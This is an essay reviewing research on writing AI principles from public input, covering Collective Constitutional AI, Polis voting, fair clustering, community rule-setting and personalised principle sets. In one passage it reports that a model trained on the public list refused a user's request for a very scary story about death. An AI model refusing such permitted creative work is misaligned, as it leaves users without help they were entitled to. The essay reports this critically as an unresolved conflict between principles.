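*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited members of the public in 2023 to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The team chose 1,002 participants to represent US adults by age, gender, income and geography, but admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends. Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people mark short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and could add their own statements after 30 votes. They cast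 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

Polis sorts participants by how they vote, and here it found two opinion groups. The researchers then gave each statement $s$ a score called *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

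A statement that 86% of each group accepts scores 0.74 and is included. If 95% of an 800-member group but only 40% of a 200-member group agrees with a statement, it would pass an ordinary vote with 84%, but its group-aware score is only 0.38. The formula ignores group size, so the smaller group can block a statement that the larger one likes.

Caputo nonetheless calls the process majoritarian and writes that a majority of voters decided on each statement. That misdescribes the selection rule, but the worry is partly right, because being able to veto principles doesn't let a minority add its own to the list. Suppose 95% of a minority wants the AI to respect its dietary rules, while 60% of the majority presses "pass" because the matter doesn't concern them. Even if everyone else in the majority agrees, the score is again 0.38.

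The larger group has a veto too. Caputo notes that the two groups disagreed strongly about a statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. That statement is missing from the final list. The rule that stops a majority from imposing its principles can also stop a minority from obtaining special protection. Only the groups that Polis detects have a veto, so a community that makes up 3% of the participants votes inside one of the two large groups.

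A fairly chosen shared list can help a minority if both of the larger groups support the protection. The public list includes a principle favoring answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own list didn't specifically mention. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which list they used. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. On BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, the public-list model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

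### Leaving out both sides

Huang and colleagues give two examples of conflicting statements that failed because participants' votes showed no consensus across the groups. One would have the AI put "the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights". The other would have it put "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". The researchers wrote both themselves, as two of the 21 "seed" statements that showed participants what to submit.

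There is a good case for leaving out both sides' rules. Neither side then has to use an assistant that follows the other's rule, and people can accept a list they wouldn't have written if it contains nothing they strongly reject. Participants also agreed about most things. On the median statement, the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes were 75 percentage points apart. Some of that agreement may be shallow, since few people oppose a principle such as being respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

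However, a model still has to choose how to respond when its list of principles doesn't cover a case. Suppose a town has asked residents to save water voluntarily during a drought, and a user wants advice on keeping a large lawn green. The model may stress the user's freedom to water the lawn or the town's need for water. Without a principle to decide between them, it will rely on whatever balance it absorbed in training, which nobody voted for or can read.

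The final list includes one principle favouring answers that encourage "the common good between humans" and another favouring answers that respect human autonomy. Participants accepted both values but couldn't agree on which should come first. The researchers dropped the two opposed statements, which were the only guidance on what to do when these values clash.

How much this matters depends on the request. If a user asks whether liberty or the common good is more important, the model can follow a principle on the list that both groups accepted and give balanced information reflecting all sides. That principle doesn't settle what to recommend for the lawn. For requests like that, including the disagreement in the list would be more useful than leaving it out, because the model could at least tell the user that people are divided or ask which consideration matters more to them.

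Anthropic's blog post about its *Collective Constitutional AI* project describes another judgement call that shaped the list, which was whether to remove duplicates. Keeping them would have preserved majority opinion better in one sense, but would also have given extra weight to ideas that several people submitted without seeing each other's versions. The team debated the question, removed the duplicates, and remained unsure whether that was right.

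### Starting from reasons and stated values

Asking people to vote on every statement becomes harder as the number of people and statements grows. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which extends ICAI and keeps most of the work automatic. GCAI derives *contextual* principles, about how to answer particular kinds of request, from the reasons annotators write for their choices. It derives *general* principles from people's written statements about how AI should behave overall. These statements matter because an annotator comparing two harmless answers has no occasion to object to a dangerous one.

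In the generation step, a language model turns each text into candidate principles. For the contextual half, Bell and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. One annotator preferred an answer because it set out a structured plan for explaining a topic, and the model turned this into a principle about providing a clear and detailed plan. ICAI would have had to infer the reason from the two answers. For the general half, they used what participants in the PRISM study had written before talking to any model. One person asked for an AI that is friendly, avoids vile responses, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. The model split this into three principles and left out the request for respect, so working from people's own words doesn't guarantee a faithful list.

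*Clustering.* Two methods replace ICAI's k-means. Hierarchical clustering groups the contextual candidates, merging those above a set level of similarity, and doesn't need a fixed number of clusters. Proportionally fair clustering groups the general candidates and is meant to keep sizeable minorities represented.

GCAI takes the five principles closest to the centre of each cluster and has a language model condense them into one, rather than picking one at random.

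*Scoring and selection.* A contextual principle's score depends on how well it predicts annotators' choices:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{relevant} + 9}$$

The added 9 mainly lowers the scores of principles that apply to few pairs. Even so, this score favors narrow principles more than ICAI's ranking does. The invented recipe principle, right on 54 of its 60 pairs, scores 0.78, while a broad principle that is right on 240 of 400 pairs scores 0.59. ICAI ranks the broad principle higher. General principles have no choices to predict, so GCAI ranks their clusters by how close together the statements are. Each source supplies half of the final list, which had ten principles in the experiments.

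### How proportionally fair clustering reserves a place

In *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) explain the idea with public parks. A city can build three parks. A third of its residents live in a sprawling suburb, and the rest live in two small, dense districts that are close to each other and far from the suburb. Standard clustering keeps distances low overall, so it puts two parks in the suburb, where people are spread out, and makes the dense districts share one. Proportional clustering gives each area its own park.

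The rule is that if there are $n$ people and $k$ centres, any $n/k$ of them are entitled to a centre. A set of centres $X$ is unfair if a group $S$ of at least that size could point to some other possible centre $y$ that is closer for every member:

$$d(i,y) < \min_{x \in X} d(i,x) \quad \text{for all } i \in S$$

The rule covers every group that is large enough, so nobody has to specify in advance which groups deserve protection. Exact solutions don't always exist, so Chen and colleagues use an approximate method in which circles grow at the same speed around all possible centres. When a circle contains $n/k$ unassigned people, the method opens a centre there and assigns them to it. This guarantees that no group of at least $n/k$ people could find a centre that cuts every member's distance by a factor of more than $1+\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4.

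In GCAI, the "people" are candidate principles, and distance measures difference in meaning. Bell and colleagues set the number of clusters so that each should represent at least three candidates. An unusual concern that a few people share can therefore get its own cluster, whereas ordinary clustering might merge it into a popular theme. But the first step splits each person's statement into several candidates, so someone who wrote a long answer counts more than someone who wrote one sentence.

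The guarantee also fails at the final selection, because GCAI keeps only the five tightest clusters of general principles. A concern that many people expressed in different ways can lose to one that a few people expressed in nearly the same words. To keep the guarantee, GCAI would have to apply the fairness rule with five centres, which would entitle any fifth of the candidates to a place. Bell and colleagues advise against using proportional clustering for the contextual half, because the prompts that annotators happened to receive may not have touched on their most serious concerns.

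The rule can give lopsided results even when fully applied. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) describes a case with eleven centres in which a large cluster should reasonably get ten and a small one should get one. Chen and colleagues' rule also permits one centre for the large cluster and ten for the small one, because everyone in the large cluster is already very close to a centre. For a list that people merely read, one sentence per view may be enough. But Constitutional AI training draws principles at random, so ten versions of a small group's principle would have ten times the influence of the large group's single one. GCAI reduces this risk by merging nearly identical clusters.

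### Do people prefer the result?

Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people online and showed 51 of them two complete sets of ten principles, one from GCAI and one from ICAI. The table shows how many favoured each set.

| Question | GCAI's set | ICAI's set | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
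| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

For the last three rows, participants rated each set separately, and the table compares their ratings.

Participants clearly preferred GCAI's list, but they may have been responding to its extra data rather than to its method. ICAI used only HelpSteer2, so its list is almost entirely about style, and several of its principles repeat the same points about detail or clear structure in slightly different words. GCAI also used the PRISM statements, and its list includes avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. Concerns about fairness appear in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but in only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations. In their written comments, participants mentioned safety, ethics or fairness 70 times, always in favour of GCAI's list. The survey can't isolate the effect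 of proportional clustering, and it doesn't test whether people with minority views feel that the list represents them.

The other 50 participants rated six principles each, without seeing either full list, and the advantage disappeared. Neither list's principles did significantly better as personal or public rules, or on six of seven other criteria. On the seventh, fairness, ICAI's principles scored 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a set as a whole. Each of ICAI's principles is unobjectionable, but the list is weak because of what it omits, which people can't see when they rate one principle at a time.

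The choice of set made little difference on benchmarks. Bell and colleagues trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each set. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 62.4% with GCAI's set and 62.1% with ICAI's, and the bias scores on BBQ were almost the same. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's answers and 37% of the ICAI model's. Standard benchmarks can therefore miss changes in behaviour that a shared set causes, although the researchers judged these answers themselves.

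GCAI also lacks the vote that gave the Polis list some public backing. People wrote the original texts, but a language model wrote the final principles, and the scoring procedure has no step in which people approve them. Bell and colleagues therefore call their lists candidates, which the people affected should discuss and ratify before a developer uses them.

### Asking more people from poorly represented groups

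A fair selection rule helps little if the data describe some people badly. To save money, developers may ask real people for only some of their choices and have a language model predict the rest from descriptions of those people. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a limited number of questions to real people so that nobody's choices are too poorly represented.

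They define a person's *utility* as the accuracy of the labels that stand for that person's choices, which is narrower than well-being. If the model gives answer A a 70% chance and the person would choose A, the error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If the person would choose B, it is $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Asking the person reduces the error to zero. Utility $U_i$ is one minus the average error over all of person $i$'s comparisons. A developer can then require a minimum average utility $\underline{u}_k$ for each group $G_k$:

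$$\frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i \in G_k} U_i \ \ge\ \underline{u}_k$$

Aiming for the highest average across everyone can violate such a minimum even when the budget could meet it. Suppose each question reduces error by 0.20 when put to a majority member and by 0.19 when put to a minority member. A developer maximising the average would keep asking the majority until there was nothing left to ask, even though asking the minority would reduce error almost as much. Ding and colleagues prove that if the budget can meet all the minimums, there are group weights for which an allocation that meets them all is optimal. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated weighted gain and can give more credit for helping people whose labels are currently poor, but it doesn't enforce the minimums directly.

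In the main experiments, the budget covered 20% of the comparisons. With equal weights, average utility among the worst-represented tenth of people rose from about 77% to 87%, compared with 82% when the questions went to people at random. When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth, that group's utility rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. But the group received more than a third of the questions, and average utility fell both overall and among the worst-represented tenth.

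These results come from simulations with invented people, whose recorded choices served as the "human" answers. The effect of which group had priority also largely disappeared after training. In the two datasets where the researchers checked, changing the priority weights moved each measure of the trained model's accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points for people in the training data. Choosing questions well did help the model predict preferences.

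When the method is used to produce a shared list of principles, it corrects the data but doesn't change how choices are counted. In the invented example about answer length, every choice by the minority was recorded correctly, and "prefer the longer answer" still lost. Collecting more of the minority's choices could reverse the result, but then the majority's principle would lose. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem because their trained model takes a description of each user as input and can give different people different answers, which a single list applied to everyone doesn't do.

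### When both principles are on the list

Suppose a fairer method includes both "prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the longer answer". An executor that takes a majority vote over the principles would count one vote for each side, so the two would cancel out. In Constitutional AI training, the model would learn from contradictory judgements. A language model that reads the whole list would have to choose which of the two to follow.

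Huang and colleagues left such choices to the model and say that conflicts between principles will need much more human input. Their public list already contains less obvious conflicts, such as the one between choosing the answer that is as helpful to the user as possible and choosing the one that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this list declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's list started telling one. Nobody had voted that avoiding fright should outweigh helping a user who wants to be frightened.

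Caputo's meta-principles are meant for this situation. They could, for instance, rank minority rights above ordinary preferences, or safety above helpfulness. Caputo suggests asking participants to decide specific cases in which principles conflict, so that the model can learn from their decisions which principle matters more. It is still unclear how best to build such priorities into a model. People may also disagree about the priorities as much as about the principles, as the votes on liberty and the common good showed.

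A ranking also suits some conflicts better than others. People who value both safety and helpfulness can agree that safety comes first in dangerous cases. But if one person wants a short answer and another wants a long answer to the same question, ranking brevity above detail means the second person never gets the answer they want. To satisfy both, the model has to give each person the length they prefer, which requires information about who is asking.

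## The case for a separate set for each group

The simplest information of this kind is which group a person belongs to. People who share a region, language or religion often also share expectations of an assistant, so a developer could infer one principle set from each group's choices.

Inferring principles for groups is more practical than inferring them for individuals because groups supply more data. One PRISM annotator has too few conversations to test a principle on, but 100 annotators from one region supply more than 500 conversations. Group members can also read the list that is supposed to describe them, reject the principles that are wrong and defend the rest in public, whereas nobody belongs to the statistical average of all users. Some groups are also communities with institutions and a shared sense of identity, so they can claim a say in the rules that affect them.

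In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated panels of US participants that each picked one language model for everybody, to test how much a panel's makeup matters. Panels of 100 white people seemed to pick better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100 did, but worse ones for non-white participants. No model pleased most people, and participants chose even the most popular one only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

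These panels chose models rather than principles, but a single principle set inferred from mostly white annotators could fail other people in the same way. However, the study's rankings based on 100 random participants were so noisy that they barely separated the top ten models. A group probably needs more than 100 members, or more choices from each, before its preferences can be distinguished from noise.

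### Two regional groups in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues found that model rankings varied by region. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama-2-7b ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. They didn't establish why, and Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to look for an explanation. Findeis and colleagues call the groups only A and B, but their descriptions match these two regions.

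For group A, they took the 30 pairs described earlier, in which Mistral-7b always won. For group B, they took 80 pairs in which its members had preferred another model to Llama-2-7b. They ran ICAI with GPT-4o six times on each collection, and each run produced five principles. They told the executor to ignore its own opinion. The table shows the average reconstruction accuracy.

| Judge | Group A's 30 pairs | Group B's 80 pairs |
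|---|---|---|
| Without principles | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| With group A's set | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| With group B's set | 50.0% | 61.5% |

Each group's set did best on its own pairs and worse than no principles on the other group's. The result is much clearer for group A. All three of its published sets favour answers that are "concise and to the point" and avoid repetition, and they raise accuracy by 19 percentage points. Group B's sets are more varied. They often favour more detailed descriptions or steps, but one also favours the answer that "emphasizes freshness and deliciousness", which is unlikely to apply to many conversations. These sets raise accuracy by only four points, or between three and four pairs out of 80, and the worst of the six runs did slightly worse than the judge without principles.

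Group A's sets predict group B's choices so poorly that reversing their predictions would match 62% of those choices, about as many as group B's own sets match. Most of what ICAI inferred about group B may therefore be a dislike of short answers.

There was no held-out test data, but the way Findeis and colleagues selected the pairs is a bigger problem. They excluded the pairs in which group A's members rejected Mistral-7b, which would have helped to show whether the members like concise answers in general. Any principle that describes how Mistral-7b's answers differ from other models' will therefore fit group A's pairs, no matter who made the choices. A useful control would be 30 pairs in which people from other regions preferred Mistral-7b. If ICAI produced the same list of principles from those pairs, the conciseness principle would reflect how Mistral-7b answers rather than what people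 in group A's region prefer.

The study therefore offers a plausible explanation for a difference that Kirk and colleagues had already found, not a general description of either group. Findeis and colleagues didn't test a pooled set on the same pairs, so their figures don't measure how much each group would lose from pooling.

### Finding groups from the choices themselves

Region of birth may be the wrong way to divide people. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) distinguishes socio-demographic groups from communities of people who vote alike. Polis detected such communities in Anthropic's public process. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, find similar groups among annotators, using only anonymous identifiers and each person's labels.

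Their annotators labelled single texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech, but the method would also work for choices between answers. It begins by comparing every two annotators on the texts that both of them labelled. Where each text gets one label, the measure of similarity is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If they agree on 70 of 100 posts and would agree on 40 by chance, kappa is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. Where a text can have several labels, the method uses Jaccard similarity, the number of labels both annotators gave divided by the number either gave. The distance between two annotators is one minus the similarity, and k-means clusters the annotators using these distances.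 Each cluster then gets its own label for each text, usually by majority vote.

The number of clusters is the smallest number of annotators on any text, preferably an odd number so that a later vote between clusters can't tie. This rule is practical and doesn't reflect how many viewpoints exist. K-means set to three clusters will return three even if all the annotators think alike, so a researcher would still need to compare the clusters with random groups of the same sizes.

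Belay and colleagues then trained models to predict the labels. In 25 of their 40 datasets, the same few people had labelled everything, so each annotator counted as a cluster. In the other 15, they could compare a vote among cluster models with a vote among models of individual annotators, and the cluster models did better in at least 11. The difference was large for a collection of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, where one of the 11 annotators had labelled 46% of the posts and another only 4%. On macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight, the vote among individual models scored 24.0 out of 100 and the vote among three cluster models scored 51.4.

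This supports the argument that groups supply enough data where individuals don't. It is weaker evidence about minority views, because the tests used the majority vote of all annotators as the "correct" label. Predictions could match a dissenting cluster's own labels perfectly and get no credit. Belay and colleagues also didn't infer any principles, although a researcher could run ICAI on each cluster's choices.

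The method also needs annotators who judged the same items, so it can't be used on PRISM. Clustering people by written descriptions of their values would avoid that requirement. With either approach, the members of a cluster may never have heard of one another. They have similar preferences but no institutions, no shared identity, and nobody to defend their rules.

### Letting communities state their own rules

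Some researchers think communities should say what they want instead of leaving an algorithm to infer it, partly because a choice between two answers can't reveal an objection to both. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) showed African American participants a conversation in which a chatbot attributes the shortage of African Americans in technology jobs to unequal access to computers and the internet. One participant called the answer partly correct but objected that it ignored the poorer services that states provide to black schools.

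STELA, a project at Google DeepMind, held eight 90-minute focus groups with 44 people from four US communities: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The participants discussed chatbot conversations that the researchers had chosen because it was unclear whether the replies were acceptable. Two researchers turned the comments into rules, and experts on each community checked the wording against what participants had said. For example, when someone complained that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user.

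The final STELA list has 38 rules, and its emphasis differs from that of developers' lists. By the researchers' classification, impartiality accounts for 21% of the STELA list and none of the list that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Avoiding harm accounts for 11% of the STELA list and 30% of Anthropic's.

The differences between the four communities are less impressive. Rules about being considerate make up 19% of the women's rules and 10% of the Southeast Asian participants', but those shares represent only four rules and three. Each community also discussed different conversations, chosen for their relevance to it, which may explain some of the differences. A few rules were specific to one community, such as the Latino participants' request that a chatbot avoid the term "illegal aliens", but all four communities wanted accurate information with sources and no harmful stereotypes.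 Bergman and colleagues merged similar rules into one list, so STELA is better evidence for consulting communities than for giving each its own set. They leave open whether developers should adapt models to particular places, and how large such a place should be.

They also acknowledge that participants didn't propose the rules themselves or control the materials. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that such control is essential. People have *procedural standing* if they can influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system, rather than only supply data to it. Without standing, even a project that consults people widely can lose what they meant. Mushkani calls this loss *ontological flattening*, in which a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category that the people affected can't easily challenge.

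One of Mushkani's examples is a two-year project on AI-generated images of public spaces. With 30 community organisations, the project collected 634 concepts and condensed them into six criteria, including safety and comfort. The training method then used majority votes to reduce people's judgements on these criteria to a preference for one image over another, although many people had marked comparisons as neutral. The trained model produced images that people liked better, so Mushkani's objection is about who decides and what information is lost in the process. Mushkani draws the evidence from three related projects on urban spaces and doesn't test whether giving communities more authority leads to better systems.

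By this standard, an ICAI group set gives the group no standing, because its members never approve or change the list.

### Groups within a national constitution

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to give groups a lasting place in a shared document. Their example is a constitution for a Danish national model, which would treat Danish and European law as a minimum. Citizens could propose and challenge provisions at any time, and a committee of citizens and developers would mark each provision as *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined*. A settled provision has one text. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves a question open, for instance when the laws of two countries conflict. A contested one has a primary text and at least one minority text of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why.

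Anyone who wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement survives informed discussion and concerns values rather than facts. A constituency must also share the disagreement, so the proposal doesn't protect a lone dissenter. Under these rules, a committee could have kept both statements about liberty and the common good that Anthropic's public process dropped. The minority text would then be available for a later revision, much as a dissenting opinion in a constitutional court sometimes becomes the law. People could also check the record to see whether the same group kept losing.

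Beltoft and colleagues leave developers to decide how a model acts on a contested provision. The model could present the range of views, refer the question to a human, or follow the primary text by default and the minority text in settings where it applies. The last option would amount to a group set for the contested provisions only.

The researchers tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. They assumed that the developers, who held half the seats, were all honest. The process passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs. It passed with up to 55% of citizens trying to insert harmful provisions, or up to 80% flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement.

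Much of this resilience comes from the honest developers. When three quarters or more of the citizens were bad actors, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% if they held half and 0% if they held a quarter. The committee is therefore safer when citizens have less power. Flooding also hurts people with a real disagreement to record. The committee granted 46% of genuine claims in those runs, averaged over all levels of bad actors. The simulation has no separate constituencies, so it can't show whether minority texts would represent the people they are meant for.

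*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected US citizens choose three complete constitutions for AI models. Members would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts that set this condition. A large community could submit its own constitution, but Frazier's outline doesn't reserve any of the three places for a minority, so the same majority could choose all three. The company, not the user, would then pick among them.

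### Do group sets stereotype their members?

A group set describes typical members but is applied to everyone in the group. If 70% of a group prefers short answers, the other 30% get answers they don't want because of where they were born or what they believe. The set can also do harm outside the assistant, since people could easily turn five sentences inferred from 30 choices into the claim that Africans want short answers. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit the same data, and that malicious people could pick one that supports a discriminatory claim. Their software displays a warning whenever it generates a principle set.

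PRISM gives some support to the objection. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predict what people talk about with a model, and only 11% of the estimated effects were statistically significant. When they grouped near-identical prompts, most groups were at least as diverse as random selection would make them. One group had seven religious and seven non-religious people asking whether God exists. People who asked the same thing still differed in which answers they preferred.

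Sometimes no division into groups would be accurate. *Are we chasing ghosts?* defines *inherent polarization* as disagreement that no known or hidden grouping of annotators can explain. For a comment with ten or more annotators, its test randomly divides them into groups of at least three people, repeats this 1,000 times, and checks whether the polarization disappears within any group. If it never does, a group's principle set would misdescribe some members however the developer divided the annotators.

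Defenders of group sets can reply that a pooled set also imposes one group's preferences on other people, without naming the group. Kirk and colleagues similarly criticise datasets that treat the preferences of particular annotators as universal. Defenders can also group annotators by what they chose instead of where they were born, as agreement-based clustering does, although the majority vote within each cluster still hides its dissenters.

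The strongest reply is to let group members write the rules and let users decide whether to adopt them. One of STELA's rules, which combines requests from three of the four communities, is that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. An assistant that followed this rule couldn't guess a user's ethnicity and apply the matching set, so the user would have to choose one.

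However, a set that someone chooses freely may still not fit them. When the women in STELA discussed a chatbot's explanation that the pay gap came from taking time out to have children, some objected that it left out women who can't have children or don't want them. An African American woman would also belong to two of STELA's four communities, and if their sets differed, she would have to choose between them or combine them.

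## The case for a separate set for each person

A personal set avoids that decision, because a developer infers it from one person's choices alone. The woman in the example would have a single list, which needn't match either community's. The same argument applies to everyone, because people differ within every group, and any list written for several people will be wrong about some of them.

Personal sets also give people control, provided the sets are in plain language. A user can read a sentence such as "prefers stories with a dark tone", recognise that it came from one evening of writing horror, and delete it. A developer could instead personalise a model by adjusting its weights for each user, but nobody can tell from millions of numbers what has been inferred about them. Members of a group can read their group's set too, but they can't correct it without changing it for everyone else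 in the group. Findeis and colleagues advise users to check that an inferred list matches their own values before relying on it. They regard being able to read the list as a safeguard, because it can pick up harmful biases from the choices it was inferred from.

The main difficulty is that few people leave more than a dozen or so recorded choices. The methods below differ mostly in how they handle this lack of data.

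### Two users of Chatbot Arena

Findeis and colleagues took the simplest approach and ran ICAI on one person's choices at a time. They picked two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 recorded choices and one with 9, and inferred three principles for each. They also changed the prompts so that the model proposing principles had to tie them to the conversation's topic. As in the PRISM study, they used GPT-4o as the executor and told it to ignore its own opinion. The table shows average reconstruction accuracy over six runs.

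| Judge | User A's 12 choices | User B's 9 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Without principles | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| With user A's set | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| With user B's set | 83.3% | 94.4% |

Each set improved predictions most for its own user. The percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because they are based on so few choices. User A's set raised the judge's correct predictions for user A from 10 to an average of 11.2 out of 12, and user B's set raised those for user B from 8 to 8.5 out of 9. User A's set lowered the number of correct predictions for user B by almost one, while user B's set made no difference for user A.

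There was no held-out data, so the researchers tested each set on the choices they had inferred it from, and three principles can fit a dozen choices partly by chance. Two of user A's published principles are also so specific to single conversations that they will hardly ever apply again. One favours the answer that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'", and the other favours getting the history of the Beatles in the right order. User B's three published sets all favour answers that avoid "abrupt or incomplete endings", which is more general, but most people share that preference. The sets show what each user asked for, jokes and history for user A and stories for user B, much more than how the two would differ if they asked for the same thing.

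Each run cost about $1.10, so money isn't the obstacle. A personal list needs either more choices from that person or a better way of using the few available.

### SynthesizeMe: a persona and some examples

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, set aside some of each person's choices to check guesses made from the rest. A language model reads a prompt and two answers without any information about the user, then reasons about which answer the user might prefer and makes a prediction. The method discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the batch of reasoning that best predicts the choices set aside. The model uses that batch to write a *persona*, a short description of the user. The method then uses the persona to select a few of the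 user's past choices as worked examples. A judge reads the persona and the examples before predicting new choices.

A principle is a rule for choosing between answers, whereas a persona describes a person. Given a persona such as "Enjoys analytical depth", the judge still has to work out which answer in a particular pair that person would prefer. Examples aren't rules either, so the judge has to generalise from them.

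For the tests, Ryan and colleagues selected 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants with at least five preference pairs each. They kept only pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly, so a judge given no information about the user does little better than chance. The table gives accuracy on unseen choices with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge.

| What the judge has | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
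|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

Information from a person's own choices helped the judge more than demographic details did. A judge given the PRISM participants' demographic details scored only 53.9%. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional choice between 2 and 15, and five choices were enough to beat a judge with no information about the user.

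But the whole gain came from the examples. The persona alone did no better than no information, and adding it to the examples didn't help. That weakens the argument about control, because the persona is the part a user could most easily read and correct. Personas seemed more useful to a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 57.4% with a persona alone, although the margins of error are about four points either way.

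Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI. A model judged that 56% of the personas from the 70B model strongly matched the statement by the person they described, while 46% to 47% strongly matched a statement by another participant chosen at random. Most of what a persona contains would therefore suit many other people.

Pooling data from all users remained a strong alternative. A reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained on thousands of choices by all kinds of users, with no information about the individual, reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised those figures by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error. A developer with plenty of data from its own users may gain more by learning what they have in common than by describing each one, at least when each user has made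 only a few choices.

### HyPerAlign: hypotheses from a person's own writing

People produce far more writing than ratings, and *HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) uses a few texts a user has written to infer up to ten hypotheses about that user, covering traits such as tone, formality and values. A system called HypoGenic proposes hypotheses, tests how well they predict the training examples, and refines the better ones. A language model then writes new text with the hypotheses in its prompt.

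The tests used emails and blog posts by ten authors and news articles by ten others, with seven training texts per author. The baseline was DITTO, which fine-tunes a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each author's texts. In an AI judge's comparisons, GPT-4 with the hypotheses beat DITTO 97% of the time on emails and blog posts and 55% of the time on news.

Those figures overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, GPT-4 writes much better than Mistral 7B regardless of its prompt. When Mistral 7B used the hypotheses, it won 67% of comparisons on both kinds of text. Second, in these main results, the judge also received the same hypotheses as its criteria for a good answer. A text written to fit a description will score well with a judge who checks it against that description, even if the description is wrong about the author. Gârbacea and Tan also describe a fairer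 test, in which the judge reads the author's own texts.

HyPerAlign's hypotheses describe how someone writes, while a principle set describes which answers someone prefers to read. These coincide if a user wants help drafting an email in their own voice, but they can differ when the user asks a question. For example, a lawyer who writes long, formal paragraphs may still want a two-line reply.

### POPI: training a model to write the summary

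SynthesizeMe and HyPerAlign rely on prompts to turn evidence about a user into a description. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for that task. The model reads a person's recorded choices and writes several candidate summaries. A second model, the generator, then uses each summary to estimate how likely the chosen and rejected answers are. A summary gets a higher reward the more it raises the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward summaries more common, and a penalty for straying from the original model helps keep the text readable. One model writes the summaries for all users, so no user needs a separate training run.

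The main tests used three datasets in which every user has a known persona, such as a child who wants science explained. The summary writer works from only four labelled pairs per user, or eight in the role-play dataset, without access to the persona. GPT-4o, which is given the persona, then judges whether the personalised answer suits that user better than an ordinary one.

On the science explanations, POPI's summaries won 64% of these comparisons without any change to the generator. Summaries by the same model before training won 47%, and putting the raw choices into the prompt won 49%, so neither beat an assistant that knew nothing about the user. For media reviews, POPI's summaries won 81%, the untrained model's summaries 58% and the raw choices 53%. For role-play, the figures were 55%, 39% and 35%, so the untrained model's summaries made the answers clearly worse than no personalisation.

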